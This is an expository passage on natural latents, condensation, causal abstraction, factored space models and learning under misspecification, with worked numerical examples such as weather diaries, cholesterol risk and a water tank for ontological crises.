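If each diary contains several independent notes about the rain, the errors shrink quickly. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the last column of the table gives the bound on his uncertainty about the rain given that latent.

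| Notes about the rain in each diary | Redundancy error (bits) | Bob's uncertainty, at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The guarantee is almost useless with one note, because the rain has only 1 bit of entropy, but with seven notes Bob's latent must almost completely determine whether it rained.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, meaning the more common side, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually agree, and the uncertainty about the first median given the second batch is only 0.058 bits. The two batches are independent given the bias, so by the theorem the bias must nearly determine the median. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

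They also give the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent over many rolls. The two halves of 1,000 rolls are independent given the bias, and each half gives a good estimate of it. But no finite number of rolls reveals every digit of the bias, so it has to be rounded to meet their definition of redundancy. A single half often fails to settle the last digit if the rounding is fine, while the two halves still share information about the removed digits if it is coarse. More rolls allow finer rounding but can't make both errors small, because each error depends on the size of the rounding step relative to the uncertainty in the estimate. The errors do become a small share of the information the two halves have in common, since that information keeps growing with the number of rolls. The temperature of a gas, another of their examples, raises the same difficulty. The definition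 works best for latents with a few clearly distinct values.

### Condensation

There may also be no single natural latent when different groups of observables share different things. Suppose a third neighbour starts a diary. All three neighbours record the rain and their own cats, and the first two, who live on the same road, also record whether it was closed. Only the rain appears in all three diaries, but it does not mediate between them, because the first two also share information about the road closure. Rain and the closure together do mediate, but the third diary doesn't reveal whether the road was closed. The three diaries therefore have no exact natural latent.

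Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) handles such cases by giving each latent variable a scope, the set of observables it helps to explain. The rain has scope {1,2,3}, the road has scope {1,2}, and each cat's scope contains only its own diary. The only requirement is that one can reconstruct every observable from the latents whose scopes include it.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches. Ordinary compression would put everything into one dense notebook, which the clerk would need for every question. A separate notebook for each question would repeat any information the answers share. The best library has a notebook for each piece of shared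 information, tagged with exactly the questions it helps to answer. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) calls this property local relevance, because typical questions need only a small part of the stored information.

Let $Y_S$ be the latent with scope $S$. For a question about a set of observables $A$, the conditioned score adds up the entropy of every latent whose scope overlaps $A$. It counts only what a latent adds to the latents with larger scopes that include its own:

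$$\chi(A) = \sum_{S\,:\,S\cap A\neq\varnothing} H\bigl(Y_S \,\big|\, Y_T \text{ for all } T\supsetneq S\bigr)$$

The clerk always fetches those broader latents too, so the narrower ones don't have to repeat their information. The score is at least $H(X_A)$, the entropy of the observables in question, because the fetched latents are enough to reconstruct them.

A question about the third diary takes 2 bits, one for the rain and one for the cat, which equals the diary's entropy. If someone bundles the rain and the road into one latent with scope {1,2,3}, the third diary takes 3 bits, because the clerk also has to fetch the road. Too narrow a scope also adds bits. If the rain is filed only under the first two diaries, the third needs its own copy, and a question about the first and third diaries takes 5 bits instead of 4. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a similar example with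 three words on a common topic, where filing the topic under only two of the words adds 1 bit to some questions.

### When condensations agree

A condensation is perfect if every question costs exactly its entropy. Let $Y_{[A]}$ stand for all the latents that the clerk fetches for $A$. The excess cost has two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\chi(A)-H(X_A) = H(Y_{[A]}\,|\,X_A) + \bigl[\chi(A)-H(Y_{[A]})\bigr]$$

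The first part is information in the fetched latents that the observables do not determine, such as the road when the question concerns only the third diary. The second is information that the latents repeat. A perfect condensation has neither, so each latent must be recoverable from each observable in its scope alone. Each latent must also be independent, given the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own, of all other latents except those whose scopes lie strictly within its own. Eisenstat proved that these two conditions are also sufficient for a perfect condensation.

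He also proved an agreement theorem for two agents that have perfect condensations of the same observables. For any scope $S$, either agent's collection of latents at $S$ and at all scopes that include $S$ determines the other agent's collection. When $S$ contains two observables, this follows from the theorem about natural latents, because each collection mediates between the observables and is recoverable from either one. A further theorem covers imperfect condensations by allowing one agent's collection to be somewhat larger, to include information that the other has stored at a nearby scope.

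The agents' collections of latents agree as wholes, but the individual latents in them can differ. Suppose a second agent files the rain under all three diaries, but replaces the road closure with a variable that is 1 if the rain and the road closure both happened or neither did. Anyone who knows this variable and whether it rained can work out whether the road was closed. The variable has 1 bit of entropy, is independent of the rain, and can be recovered from either of the first two diaries, so this condensation is also perfect. Most people would find the second agent's concept bizarre, but it scores as well as "the road was closed".

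Demski says that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way to represent things, and that Eisenstat is more interested in what agents happen to have in common. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation nevertheless identifies a correct set of latents up to relabelling. The road example limits this claim further, because even a perfect score leaves some freedom in how to divide information between a latent and those above it.

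### How the two theories are related

Every natural latent $\Lambda$ gives a condensation in which $\Lambda$ is filed under all the observables and each observable $X_i$ under itself. The number of extra bits a question takes is the mediation error for the observables it asks about plus the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing them, so it is at most the sum of the natural latent's two errors. With two diaries that each contain one note about the rain, a question about one diary takes 1.47 bits instead of 1, and the extra 0.47 bits are exactly the redundancy error. A question about both diaries takes 1.94 bits instead of 1.68. The excess is smaller, at 0.26 bits, because two notes give better evidence about the rain than one.

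In the other direction, a condensation gives only a weaker kind of natural latent. The collection of all latents that help to explain more than one observable mediates between the observables, but recovering it may require all but one of them. In the diary example, this collection consists of the rain and the road. Any two of the three diaries are enough to recover both facts, but the third diary alone is not. The collection is a natural latent in the full sense if nearly all the information shared among any of the observables is common to all of them.

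For a single piece of information common to every observable, the agreement theorem for condensation reduces to the one for natural latents. Condensation is therefore the more general theory, but it gives a weaker guarantee for each separate concept.

### Worlds that do not condense

Some observables have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. One example is the staircase lamp, which is on when its two switches are in different positions. Any two of the three observables determine the third, so together they have 2 bits of entropy, but any two are independent. A variable that could be recovered from either member of a pair alone would therefore have to be constant, which means no information can be stored once and shared between observables. The clerk has to store each observable separately, and needs 3 bits instead of 2 to answer a question about all three. Demski attributes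 such failures to the fact that interaction information, a measure of what three variables share, can be negative.

Perfect condensation also requires every observable in a concept's scope to reveal the concept, which is rarely true of evidence about the world. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore proposes almost perfect condensation, which limits the number of latents and keeps an approximate version of the independence condition. It requires only that each latent, along with those above it, be recoverable from any sufficiently large group of the observables in its scope.

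Eisenstat's example begins with a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but many sums that involve the same die reveal a lot about its bias. The biases can therefore serve as shared concepts, provided that each die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones. Eisenstat describes the result he expects but doesn't fully state or prove it. If two almost perfect condensations both have latents with clearly different scopes, their latents should match one-to-one. If neither does, a small set of latents in one should still determine each latent in the other.

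Eisenstat admits that his example is artificial and that more natural cases may not fit. A model of a picture of a tree might have one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for each branch. One can infer the overall shape without looking at a branch that covers a tiny part of the tree, but the shape is harder to separate from the details of a branch that covers a third of it. A good theory should still describe what two such models of the tree have in common.

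Two agents might, for example, model a random walk of 1,000 steps, each equally likely to be forward or back. The first agent's main latent is the walker's position after 500 steps, and it then adds positions that divide each half, and so on. The second agent does the same with different dividing points, so it has no main latent that corresponds to step 500. The position after 500 steps has about 5.5 bits of entropy, but only about 1.5 bits remain if the second agent knows the positions after 496 and 504 steps. Both models make the walk's past and future independent at every dividing point, so neither is mistaken. Their concepts correspond in small groups instead of one to one, and Eisenstat suggests that this may be the right kind of agreement to expect in such cases.

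### What the theorems assume

Both theories assume that agents agree on the probabilities of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell's bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but their translation theorem assumes that this agreement is exact. Suppose Bob wrongly thinks that the two diaries are unrelated. They are then independent in his model, so he doesn't need a latent, and his model contains nothing from which Alice could recover the rain. Bounded agents with different amounts of memory will often disagree about probabilities in this way. However, the agents need to agree only about the two observables in question.

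The agents must also divide the world into the same observables. Suppose there are four accurate thermometers, two in a cellar and two in a greenhouse, and the two temperatures are unrelated. If each observable consists of one cellar reading and one greenhouse reading, the natural latent is the pair of temperatures. If one observable consists of both cellar readings and the other of both greenhouse readings, the observables are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant. Two agents who use different divisions can therefore find different natural latents in the same data. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables as separate in space or time, a division that many physical agents could share. Demski treats the variables as questions that already interest the agents. He concedes that any division of observations into variables is already a conceptual frame, so the theory explains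 how agents who share some concepts can come to share others.

Neither theory limits how much computation an agent can do. If Bob's latent is a one-to-one encryption of Alice's, the two count as the same concept under the theorems, even though Alice may be unable to compute the translation. Wentworth and Lorell recognise part of this difficulty when they write that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. To be useful for a bounded agent, a theorem would have to guarantee a translation that the agent could compute, perhaps by replacing entropy with a measure of usable information.

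Condensation also depends on how it models retrieval. Demski finds it artificial to assume that visitors ask several questions at once and that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. If visitors asked one question at a time and storage space didn't matter, the clerk would do best to keep a separate compressed answer to each question, and there would be no shared concepts. Shared concepts would become useful again if the clerk had to save space. Demski suggests studying the trade-off between storage space and retrieval effort, which would bring the theory closer to agents with limited memory.

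### Whether different minds converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts. The translation theorem shows that Bob's latent determines Alice's natural latent. But Bob may store the whole first diary and never separate the rain from the cat, so the theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis.

In a detailed 2023 critique of Wentworth's research, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner similarly objected that the theorems then available did not support the main claims about what minds learn. They also argued that important results described only an infinite limit and that there was little experimental evidence. Wentworth and Lorell have since answered the second objection with theorems that give error bounds for finite cases. For the first, they offer an intuitive argument. A natural latent is the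 smallest variable that explains everything two observables have in common, so a system that must predict one from the other through a narrow channel benefits from using it. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either observable alone, so a system that must keep working when it loses one of them benefits from tracking it. Bounded agents plausibly face both pressures, but the argument applies only where a natural latent exists, and nobody has shown that ordinary training is strong enough to find it.

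Wentworth and Lorell also argue that convergence is common in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings before hearing the words. Neural networks contain features that people can interpret, and researchers can often combine parts of different networks successfully. But these observations have other possible explanations. Babies share similar brains, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may acquire human concepts from human descriptions rather than from the structure of the world. Evidence from systems with more independent origins would be stronger.

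In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a common representation of the world. They compared language models with vision models by checking whether both represented the same items as close neighbours. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, which suggested that the two were converging. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences. The two kinds of data are also not fully independent, because people write the captions and choose what to photograph.

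More recent experiments test narrower claims. Those by Shai, Ehrlich and their colleagues are good evidence that training can lead networks to represent the variables a theory predicts, although the experiments used much simpler worlds.

Kirchner applied the condensation score to trained networks. He extracted yes-or-no concepts using a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns many features, only a few of which are active at once), principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which a network's activity varies most), and random directions. He set each concept's scope to the positions in the text with which it was correlated, then measured how many bits the concepts saved compared with storing every position separately.

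In artificial data with seven shared yes-or-no facts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It scored best when each concept was active 15% of the time, the true frequency of the facts. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, in both a small transformer and GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its top concept there responded to "once upon a time there was a".

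The ranking changed on a task in which GPT-2 small was given five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The shared information was which of 50 possible words came first. The sparse autoencoder's top four concepts each identified a single word, so together they provide about 0.56 bits of information about which word came first. Principal component analysis scored much better with four coarser concepts, each active for about a fifth of the words, which together can provide up to 2.9 bits. Methods therefore score higher when their concepts have the same form as the information in the data, and no method was best in every case.

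On random 12-token passages from the web, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner points out that real text may still contain shared concepts that do not line up with fixed positions, and that grammatical units such as phrases might make better observables. Choosing observables is again the problem of how to divide the world. A better division would not remove the computational problem, because the number of possible scopes doubles with every added observable and reaches about $10^{15}$ for 50 observables.

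Kirchner's experiment compares ways of extracting concepts, and he states that it doesn't test whether good condensations agree. To test that, he proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their top concepts determine each other at the same scopes. Agreement would support the theorem's relevance to real networks, but two autoencoders with the same design could also agree because they share biases. A more demanding test would compare different methods, applied to networks with different designs and training data.

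## Models of the same world at several levels of detail

A shared concept such as temperature often belongs to a coarse model of something that can also be modelled in much more detail. A litre of gas contains about $10^{22}$ molecules, but an agent deciding whether to open a window needs only the temperature. Similarly, engineers design whole computers in ones and zeros. Under one common standard, they treat a voltage below 0.8 volts as a 0 and a voltage above 2 volts as a 1. But if a chip fails because one of its wires is at 1.4 volts, they have to go back to the more detailed model and think about voltages.

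An agent that switches between models needs them to agree about what its actions would do. The theory of causal abstraction defines this agreement.

### Interventions and the consistency condition

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of other variables and of background factors that the model does not explain. An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with $X=x$ and leaves the other equations alone. This lets the model distinguish setting a variable from observing it. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain.

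*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses the history of cholesterol research to illustrate the problem of matching two causal models. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that changed it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced the disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. The paper cites a consensus that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective.

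Suppose a patient's risk score is $D = 10 + L - H$, where $L$ and $H$ are the levels of LDL and HDL.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Diet that raises LDL | 4 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Diet that raises HDL | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Both diets set the total to 5, but one raises the risk and the other lowers it, so raising the total to 5 has no single effect on risk. Later drug trials and genetic studies cast doubt on whether raising HDL helps, but the effect of changing the total would still be ambiguous even if HDL did not affect risk.

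To state the general condition, let $\tau$ be the map from detailed states to coarse ones, which here adds $L$ and $H$ and keeps $D$. Let $\omega$ be a map from detailed interventions to coarse ones. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed detailed intervention $i$,

$$\tau\bigl(P_{\text{detailed}}^{do(i)}\bigr) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{do(\omega(i))}$$

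The left-hand side is computed by intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result, and the right-hand side by coarsening the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model. If both diets correspond to setting the total to 5, the right-hand side gives a single prediction, but the left-hand side gives a risk of 13 for one diet and 11 for the other, so no equation for the coarse model can match both.

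Sums and averages work well when the detailed causes have equal effects. Suppose two taps feed three tanks, and every litre from either tap adds one litre to the tanks' total. If the taps supply 3 litres and 1 litre, the average tap supplies 2 litres and the average tank gains $4/3$ litres. The average gain is always two thirds of the average supply, however the supply is divided between the taps. In the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL have opposite effects, so their sum does not determine the overall effect, but their difference, $L-H$, would be an exact coarse variable.

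A coarse model can also leave out time. Suppose that each hour, a room's temperature above the outdoors becomes a quarter of its current value, plus half that of the room next door, plus 2 °C from a heater. The neighbouring room follows the same rule. Both rooms settle at 8 °C above the outdoors, and if someone holds the second at 2 °C, the first settles at 4 °C. The settled temperatures obey

$$Y_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}Y_2 + \tfrac{8}{3}$$

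and the same equation with the rooms exchanged. Each temperature now depends on the other, although in the hourly model causes always come before their effects. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that equilibrium models of this kind are exact transformations of the processes behind them, which explains how a sound causal model can contain a loop.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require $\omega$ to preserve the order in which one intervention can build on another. Suppose one tank holds exactly 1 litre and another holds an unknown amount. Emptying the second tank sets the total to 1, and then emptying the first as well sets it to 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model, but in a model of the total alone, the total cannot be set to both 1 and 0, so their definition excludes this mapping.

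### Tightening the definition

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformations are too easy to find, because the modeller chooses $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. This can hide a difference between the two diets in the cholesterol example. If the background factors are fixed, the modeller could match the first diet with "set the total to 5 and the risk to 13" and the second with "set the total to 5 and the risk to 11". The condition then holds, but only because the coarse model treats a diet as if it set the risk directly.

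One of Beckers and Halpern's examples can be restated with two pairs of lamps. In the first pair, the second lamp copies the first, and the only allowed interventions set the first lamp. In the second pair, the lamps are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same position. If $\omega$ matches these interventions, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though one lamp controls the other only in the first model.

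They fix this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. Before the equations are applied, each intervention leaves some set of states possible. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if $\tau$ maps the detailed states left possible onto exactly the coarse states left possible. The first diet fixes LDL and HDL but not the risk, so it must correspond to setting only the total, which closes the loophole. They also require every coarse state to have a detailed counterpart, so that the coarse model cannot contain extra possibilities.

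Some detailed interventions then have no coarse version. In another of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the coarse model records only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group sets its total, but setting one vote to "yes" only rules out a total of zero, which is not an intervention in the coarse model. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also avoids the need for a separate $\omega$, but by building causal models from probabilities instead of equations.

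Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every intervention in the coarse model has a detailed counterpart. Even simple summaries can fail this condition. For example, a coarse model of a 100 by 100 grid of pixels might record how many are black in the upper half and how many are black in the left half. No intervention on the pixels can make the upper count 5,000 and the left count 0, because the two halves share 2,500 pixels.

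The most practical type is a constructive abstraction. This is a strong abstraction that divides the detailed variables into separate clusters, gives each cluster its own coarse variable and ignores any variables left over. The voting model groups voters this way. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. Whether these examples refute the conjecture depends on those conditions.

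### Approximate agreement

Coarse models in science rarely match detailed ones exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the two routes end up. Let $M_L(u,i)$ be the detailed state that results from intervention $i$ when the background factors are $u$, and let $M_H$ be the coarse model. The coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$ if, for some way $\tau_U$ of translating the background factors,

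$$\max_{i,\,u}\; d\bigl(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))\bigr) \le \alpha$$

where $d$ is a distance between coarse states that the modeller chooses. If the two diets are the only interventions, a coarse model that predicts a risk of 12 when the total is 5 has an error of 1. No other prediction has a smaller worst-case error.

Judging a coarse model by its worst-case error can be too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70 °F does not usually consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even though the average could still be 70 °F. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. Suppose 90% of the diets that raise total cholesterol to 5 do so through LDL. A model that predicts a risk of 13 has an average error of 0.2, because it is right nine times in ten and wrong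 by 2 otherwise. If people switch to foods that mostly raise HDL, so that only 10% of these diets work through LDL, the model's average error rises to 1.8, even though the effect of cholesterol on the heart has not changed. The accuracy of a coarse causal model can therefore depend on the habits of the people who use it.

Errors can also grow as an agent moves between levels. Beckers and colleagues show that if a detailed model is slightly wrong, an exact abstraction of it may be very wrong about the real system, because distance is defined differently at the two levels. For example, a model of an election with 99 voters that gets one vote wrong describes the voters almost perfectly, but it can predict the wrong winner if the true result is 50 to 49.

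### A common form for the definitions

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, observe that there is still no consensus about which definition suits which situation. Using category theory, they show that many of the definitions have the same form. They treat a model as a set of components that together answer queries, such as "what happens to the risk if someone sets the total?" If $Q_H$ is a coarse query and $Q_L$ a corresponding detailed one, consistency requires

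$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau$$

Answering the detailed query and then translating the answer must give the same result as translating the inputs and then answering the coarse query. This condition resembles the definition of a structure-preserving map between a world and a model, except that queries replace steps in time.

The definitions differ in whether they match queries starting from the detailed model or the coarse one. In an upward abstraction, one starts with specific detailed interventions, such as the two diets, and finds the coarse intervention that corresponds to each, as Rubenstein and colleagues did. In a downward abstraction, one starts with a coarse query and identifies the detailed variables used to answer it. Lorenz and Tull argue that most of the familiar definitions are more naturally downward, because they match the variables first and derive the specific values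 from that match.

Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stronger requirement, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each mechanism of the coarse model has to pass the consistency test separately. Without this requirement, a coarse model might answer whole queries correctly even though some of its mechanisms match no part of the detailed model. They prove when a constructive abstraction meets the requirement, but leave open how often typical examples do.

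### Both levels in one causal model

In all these accounts, the two levels are separate models with a map between them. An embedded agent may want a single model that contains both, since it might measure a temperature at one moment and a molecule's speed at the next. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows why the usual tool, a causal graph, cannot generally provide one.

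In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and a rule called d-separation specifies which variables are independent once others are known. Ideally, the graph implies all the independences that hold and no others. No graph can do this for the energies of all the molecules in a gas, the temperature (a function of those energies), and the reading of a slightly inaccurate thermometer. Once the temperature is known, the energies provide no further information about the reading. Once the energies are known, the temperature provides none either, because the energies determine it. In any graph, these two facts together would imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and the temperature, which is false.

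Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space, which describes each possible state of the world by the values of independent factors, much as coordinates describe a point. Any quantity that can be computed from the state is a variable, whether it is detailed or coarse. The history of a variable is the set of factors it depends on. For the gas, the factors could be the energy of each molecule and the error of the thermometer, if these are independent. The history of the temperature is then the set of all the molecules' energies, and the history of the reading also includes the error.

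Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. The main theorem says that this holds exactly when they are statistically independent under every assignment of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. Independence under a single assignment is not enough. For example, the staircase lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions. Its history contains both switches, so it is not structurally independent of either. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the lamp is still statistically independent of each switch, but only because the odds are even. If each switch is up 90% of the time, the lamp is on 10% of the time when the first switch is up and 90% of the time when it is down.

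The theorem also covers independence given a further fact, and a history can grow when an agent learns such a fact. If two coins are separate factors, the history of the first coin includes only that coin, but once the agent learns that the coins match, it includes both.

Histories also order variables in time. One variable comes before another if the second's history contains all of the first's and more. One molecule's energy therefore comes before the temperature, which comes before the thermometer reading. The full list of energies has the same history as the temperature, so neither comes first. This fits the intuition that molecules do not cause the temperature in the way that the temperature causes the reading.

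The choice of factors determines much of the causal content. The four possible positions of the two switches can be described by the switches themselves, or by the first switch and the lamp, with the second switch computed from them. If all four positions are equally likely, the data fit both descriptions, but the two switches are structurally independent only when they are the factors. The theorem covers independence but not the effects of interventions, so it does not replace causal abstraction. A factored space for a gas describes how the levels are related, but it contains every combination of molecular energies, which is more than a bounded agent could store.

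### When any network can implement any algorithm

Researchers also use causal abstraction to find out what a neural network computes. The network is the detailed model, and a proposed algorithm is the coarse one. To test the proposal, they run the network on one input but replace the activity thought to hold an intermediate result with the corresponding activity from another input. They then check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if the same intermediate result were replaced. Ehrlich and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they replaced a network's belief about one machine.

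An intermediate result may be spread over many artificial neurons, so the researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activity into separate parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity. The activity then identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's intermediate results from it.

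The formal definition still requires the algorithm to give the same final answers as the network, so only claims about how the network reaches those answers become empty under the theorem. This is the same problem as with the rock and the weather record, because the information can be in the map rather than the network. Testing interventions as well as observations does not remove this problem.

The experiments support the theorem. Sutter and colleagues measured how often the output after a swap matched the algorithm's. When the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", flexible maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random, untrained weights. These maps also succeeded in the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task themselves, so the map must have supplied some of the missing computation. In a different task,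 comparing pairs of objects, earlier researchers had found the first layer easiest to match to the algorithms. This difference between layers disappeared with more powerful maps.

Researchers usually avoid the triviality result by allowing only linear maps. This assumes that networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A stricter option is to require each intermediate result to have its own set of neurons, as in a constructive abstraction, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Allowing nonlinear maps lets researchers find more complicated representations, but they have no principled way to decide how complicated a map can be before its success is no longer informative.

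As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy on the sentence task, which suggests that the complexity of the map is itself informative. Counting the map's length as part of the explanation, as the minimum description length principle does for models, would favor simpler maps, although the result would depend on how length is measured. An agent using its own coarse model also has to compute the map itself. A thermometer turns the motion of molecules into a temperature with almost no computation, but a map that takes longer to compute than the detailed prediction would save the agent no time.

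### When the objects in the model change

An agent may also replace its detailed model with one that contains different things, which can leave its goal undefined. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and proposed a procedure for resolving it.

De Blanc considered models with finitely many states, in which each action changes the state with known probabilities and each state produces observations with known probabilities. His procedure looks for probabilistic maps between the two sets of states, in both directions, that make each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $\varphi(s'\,|\,s)$ is the weight that the best map gives to old state $s'$ as a translation of new state $s$, the new utility is an average of the old ones:

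$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\,|\,s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Suppose an agent believes that a water tank is either empty, with utility 0, or full, with utility 1. One action fills the tank, another drains it, and a gauge shows which state it is in. The agent then discovers that the tank can also be half full, and that each action changes the level by only half a tank. At half full, the gauge is equally likely to show "full" or "empty". The full and empty states have obvious counterparts in the old model. The half-full state resembles both old states equally, so the natural translation gives each a weight of one half and a half-full tank a utility of 0.5.

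That is reasonable if the agent wants drinking water. If it needs a full tank to put out a fire, a half-full tank should be worth 0. The states, actions and observations are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only these can determine which value is right. The old utility function did not contain this information because the agent had never needed it.

Symmetry causes a different failure. Suppose a button flips a hidden switch between two positions, and an agent values one of them but observes nothing that depends on the switch's position. If the new model also has two such positions, they can be paired with the old ones in two ways. Both pairings preserve the model's behaviour perfectly, but one reverses the agent's goal.

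The procedure also returns an answer even when there may be no good one. If the old model contained spirits and the agent valued their happiness, the best available map would still assign some utility to states of a world without spirits. A large mismatch would be a warning, but the procedure sets no threshold above which the agent should give up the goal.

The agent can easily keep its goal if the old model is an exact causal abstraction of the new one through a map $\tau$. It sets $U_{\text{new}}(s) = U_{\text{old}}(\tau(s))$. This is one way to formalize Demski and Garrabrant's observation that people's values survive changes in physical theory because those values concern high-level things. But a goal that stays well defined may no longer serve its purpose. A doctor who aimed to lower total cholesterol can still calculate the total after learning about LDL and HDL. But the doctor wanted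 to lower it only to make patients healthier, and the new model shows that lowering it may not do that.

### Choosing a level and resolving contradictions

Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Consistency is not enough, because a model with a single state is consistent with any world but useless. Natural latents are candidates for coarse variables that other agents could share, and a bisimulation keeps whatever affects the rewards of one task. The choice still depends on what the agent wants to predict or do.

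The approximate theory helps an agent decide when to use a more detailed model. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug whenever a patient's predicted risk exceeds 15. A coarse model predicts 12 with an error of at most 1, so the detailed model could not change the decision. If the threshold were 12.5, the true risk could be on either side of it. Measuring LDL and HDL separately would then be worthwhile if it cost less than the expected harm from a wrong prescription.

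The agent can't easily know how large the coarse model's error is. To calculate it directly, the agent would have to run the detailed model for every intervention, which is the work it wanted to avoid. It could instead rely on an existing analysis or on its record of past predictions, but that record covers only the kinds of intervention it has already tried. An agent that tries a new kind, such as a drug that raises only HDL, has a good reason to return to the detailed model even if the coarse one has never failed.

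The same error measure gives a first test for contradictions between levels. If two predictions differ by less than the known error, the agent can treat the difference as approximation. A larger difference means that something is wrong, but the theory does not identify whether it is the coarse model, the detailed model, the map between them or the assumed mix of interventions. In the cholesterol trials, the conflicting results came from the coarse variable. In other cases the detailed model may be wrong, and only further observation can settle the question. For the wire at 1.4 volts, neither model is wrong. The voltage is outside the range in which the map to ones and zeros is defined, so the coarse model has no prediction to compare.

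Two coarse models can also conflict when neither is finer than the other. The number of black pixels in the upper half of the grid is a sound coarse variable by itself, and so is the number in the left half. In one model, an agent can make the whole upper half black, and in the other, it can make the whole left half white. The agent cannot do both because the halves overlap, and it can discover this only by translating both plans into a model that contains the shared pixels.

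## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

When an agent's models contradict each other, all of them may be wrong, and a bounded agent should expect this. Most guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the agent assigns positive probability to a hypothesis that is true. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions eventually match its environment, at least for the policy it keeps following. One useful guarantee still holds when realizability fails.

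### What Bayesian learning still guarantees

Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that $h$ gives to the data $x$. The agent's own probability for the data is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

$$P(x) = \sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,h'(x) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,h(x)$$

Taking logarithms gives

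$$-\log_2 P(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The left-hand side is the agent's cumulative log loss, which is its total surprise at the data, measured in bits. It exceeds the loss of the best hypothesis by at most the negative log of that hypothesis's prior. An agent with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses therefore loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, even over a million observations. This bound holds however the data were generated.

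Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts according to how well they have predicted so far. They point out that Solomonoff's prior is therefore competitive with every computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. This guarantee covers only predictions, and the known results on how well AIXI acts all assume that the true world is among the hypotheses (realizability).

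### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. It starts with equal confidence in both. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them, so after some number of flips the odds are

$$2^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

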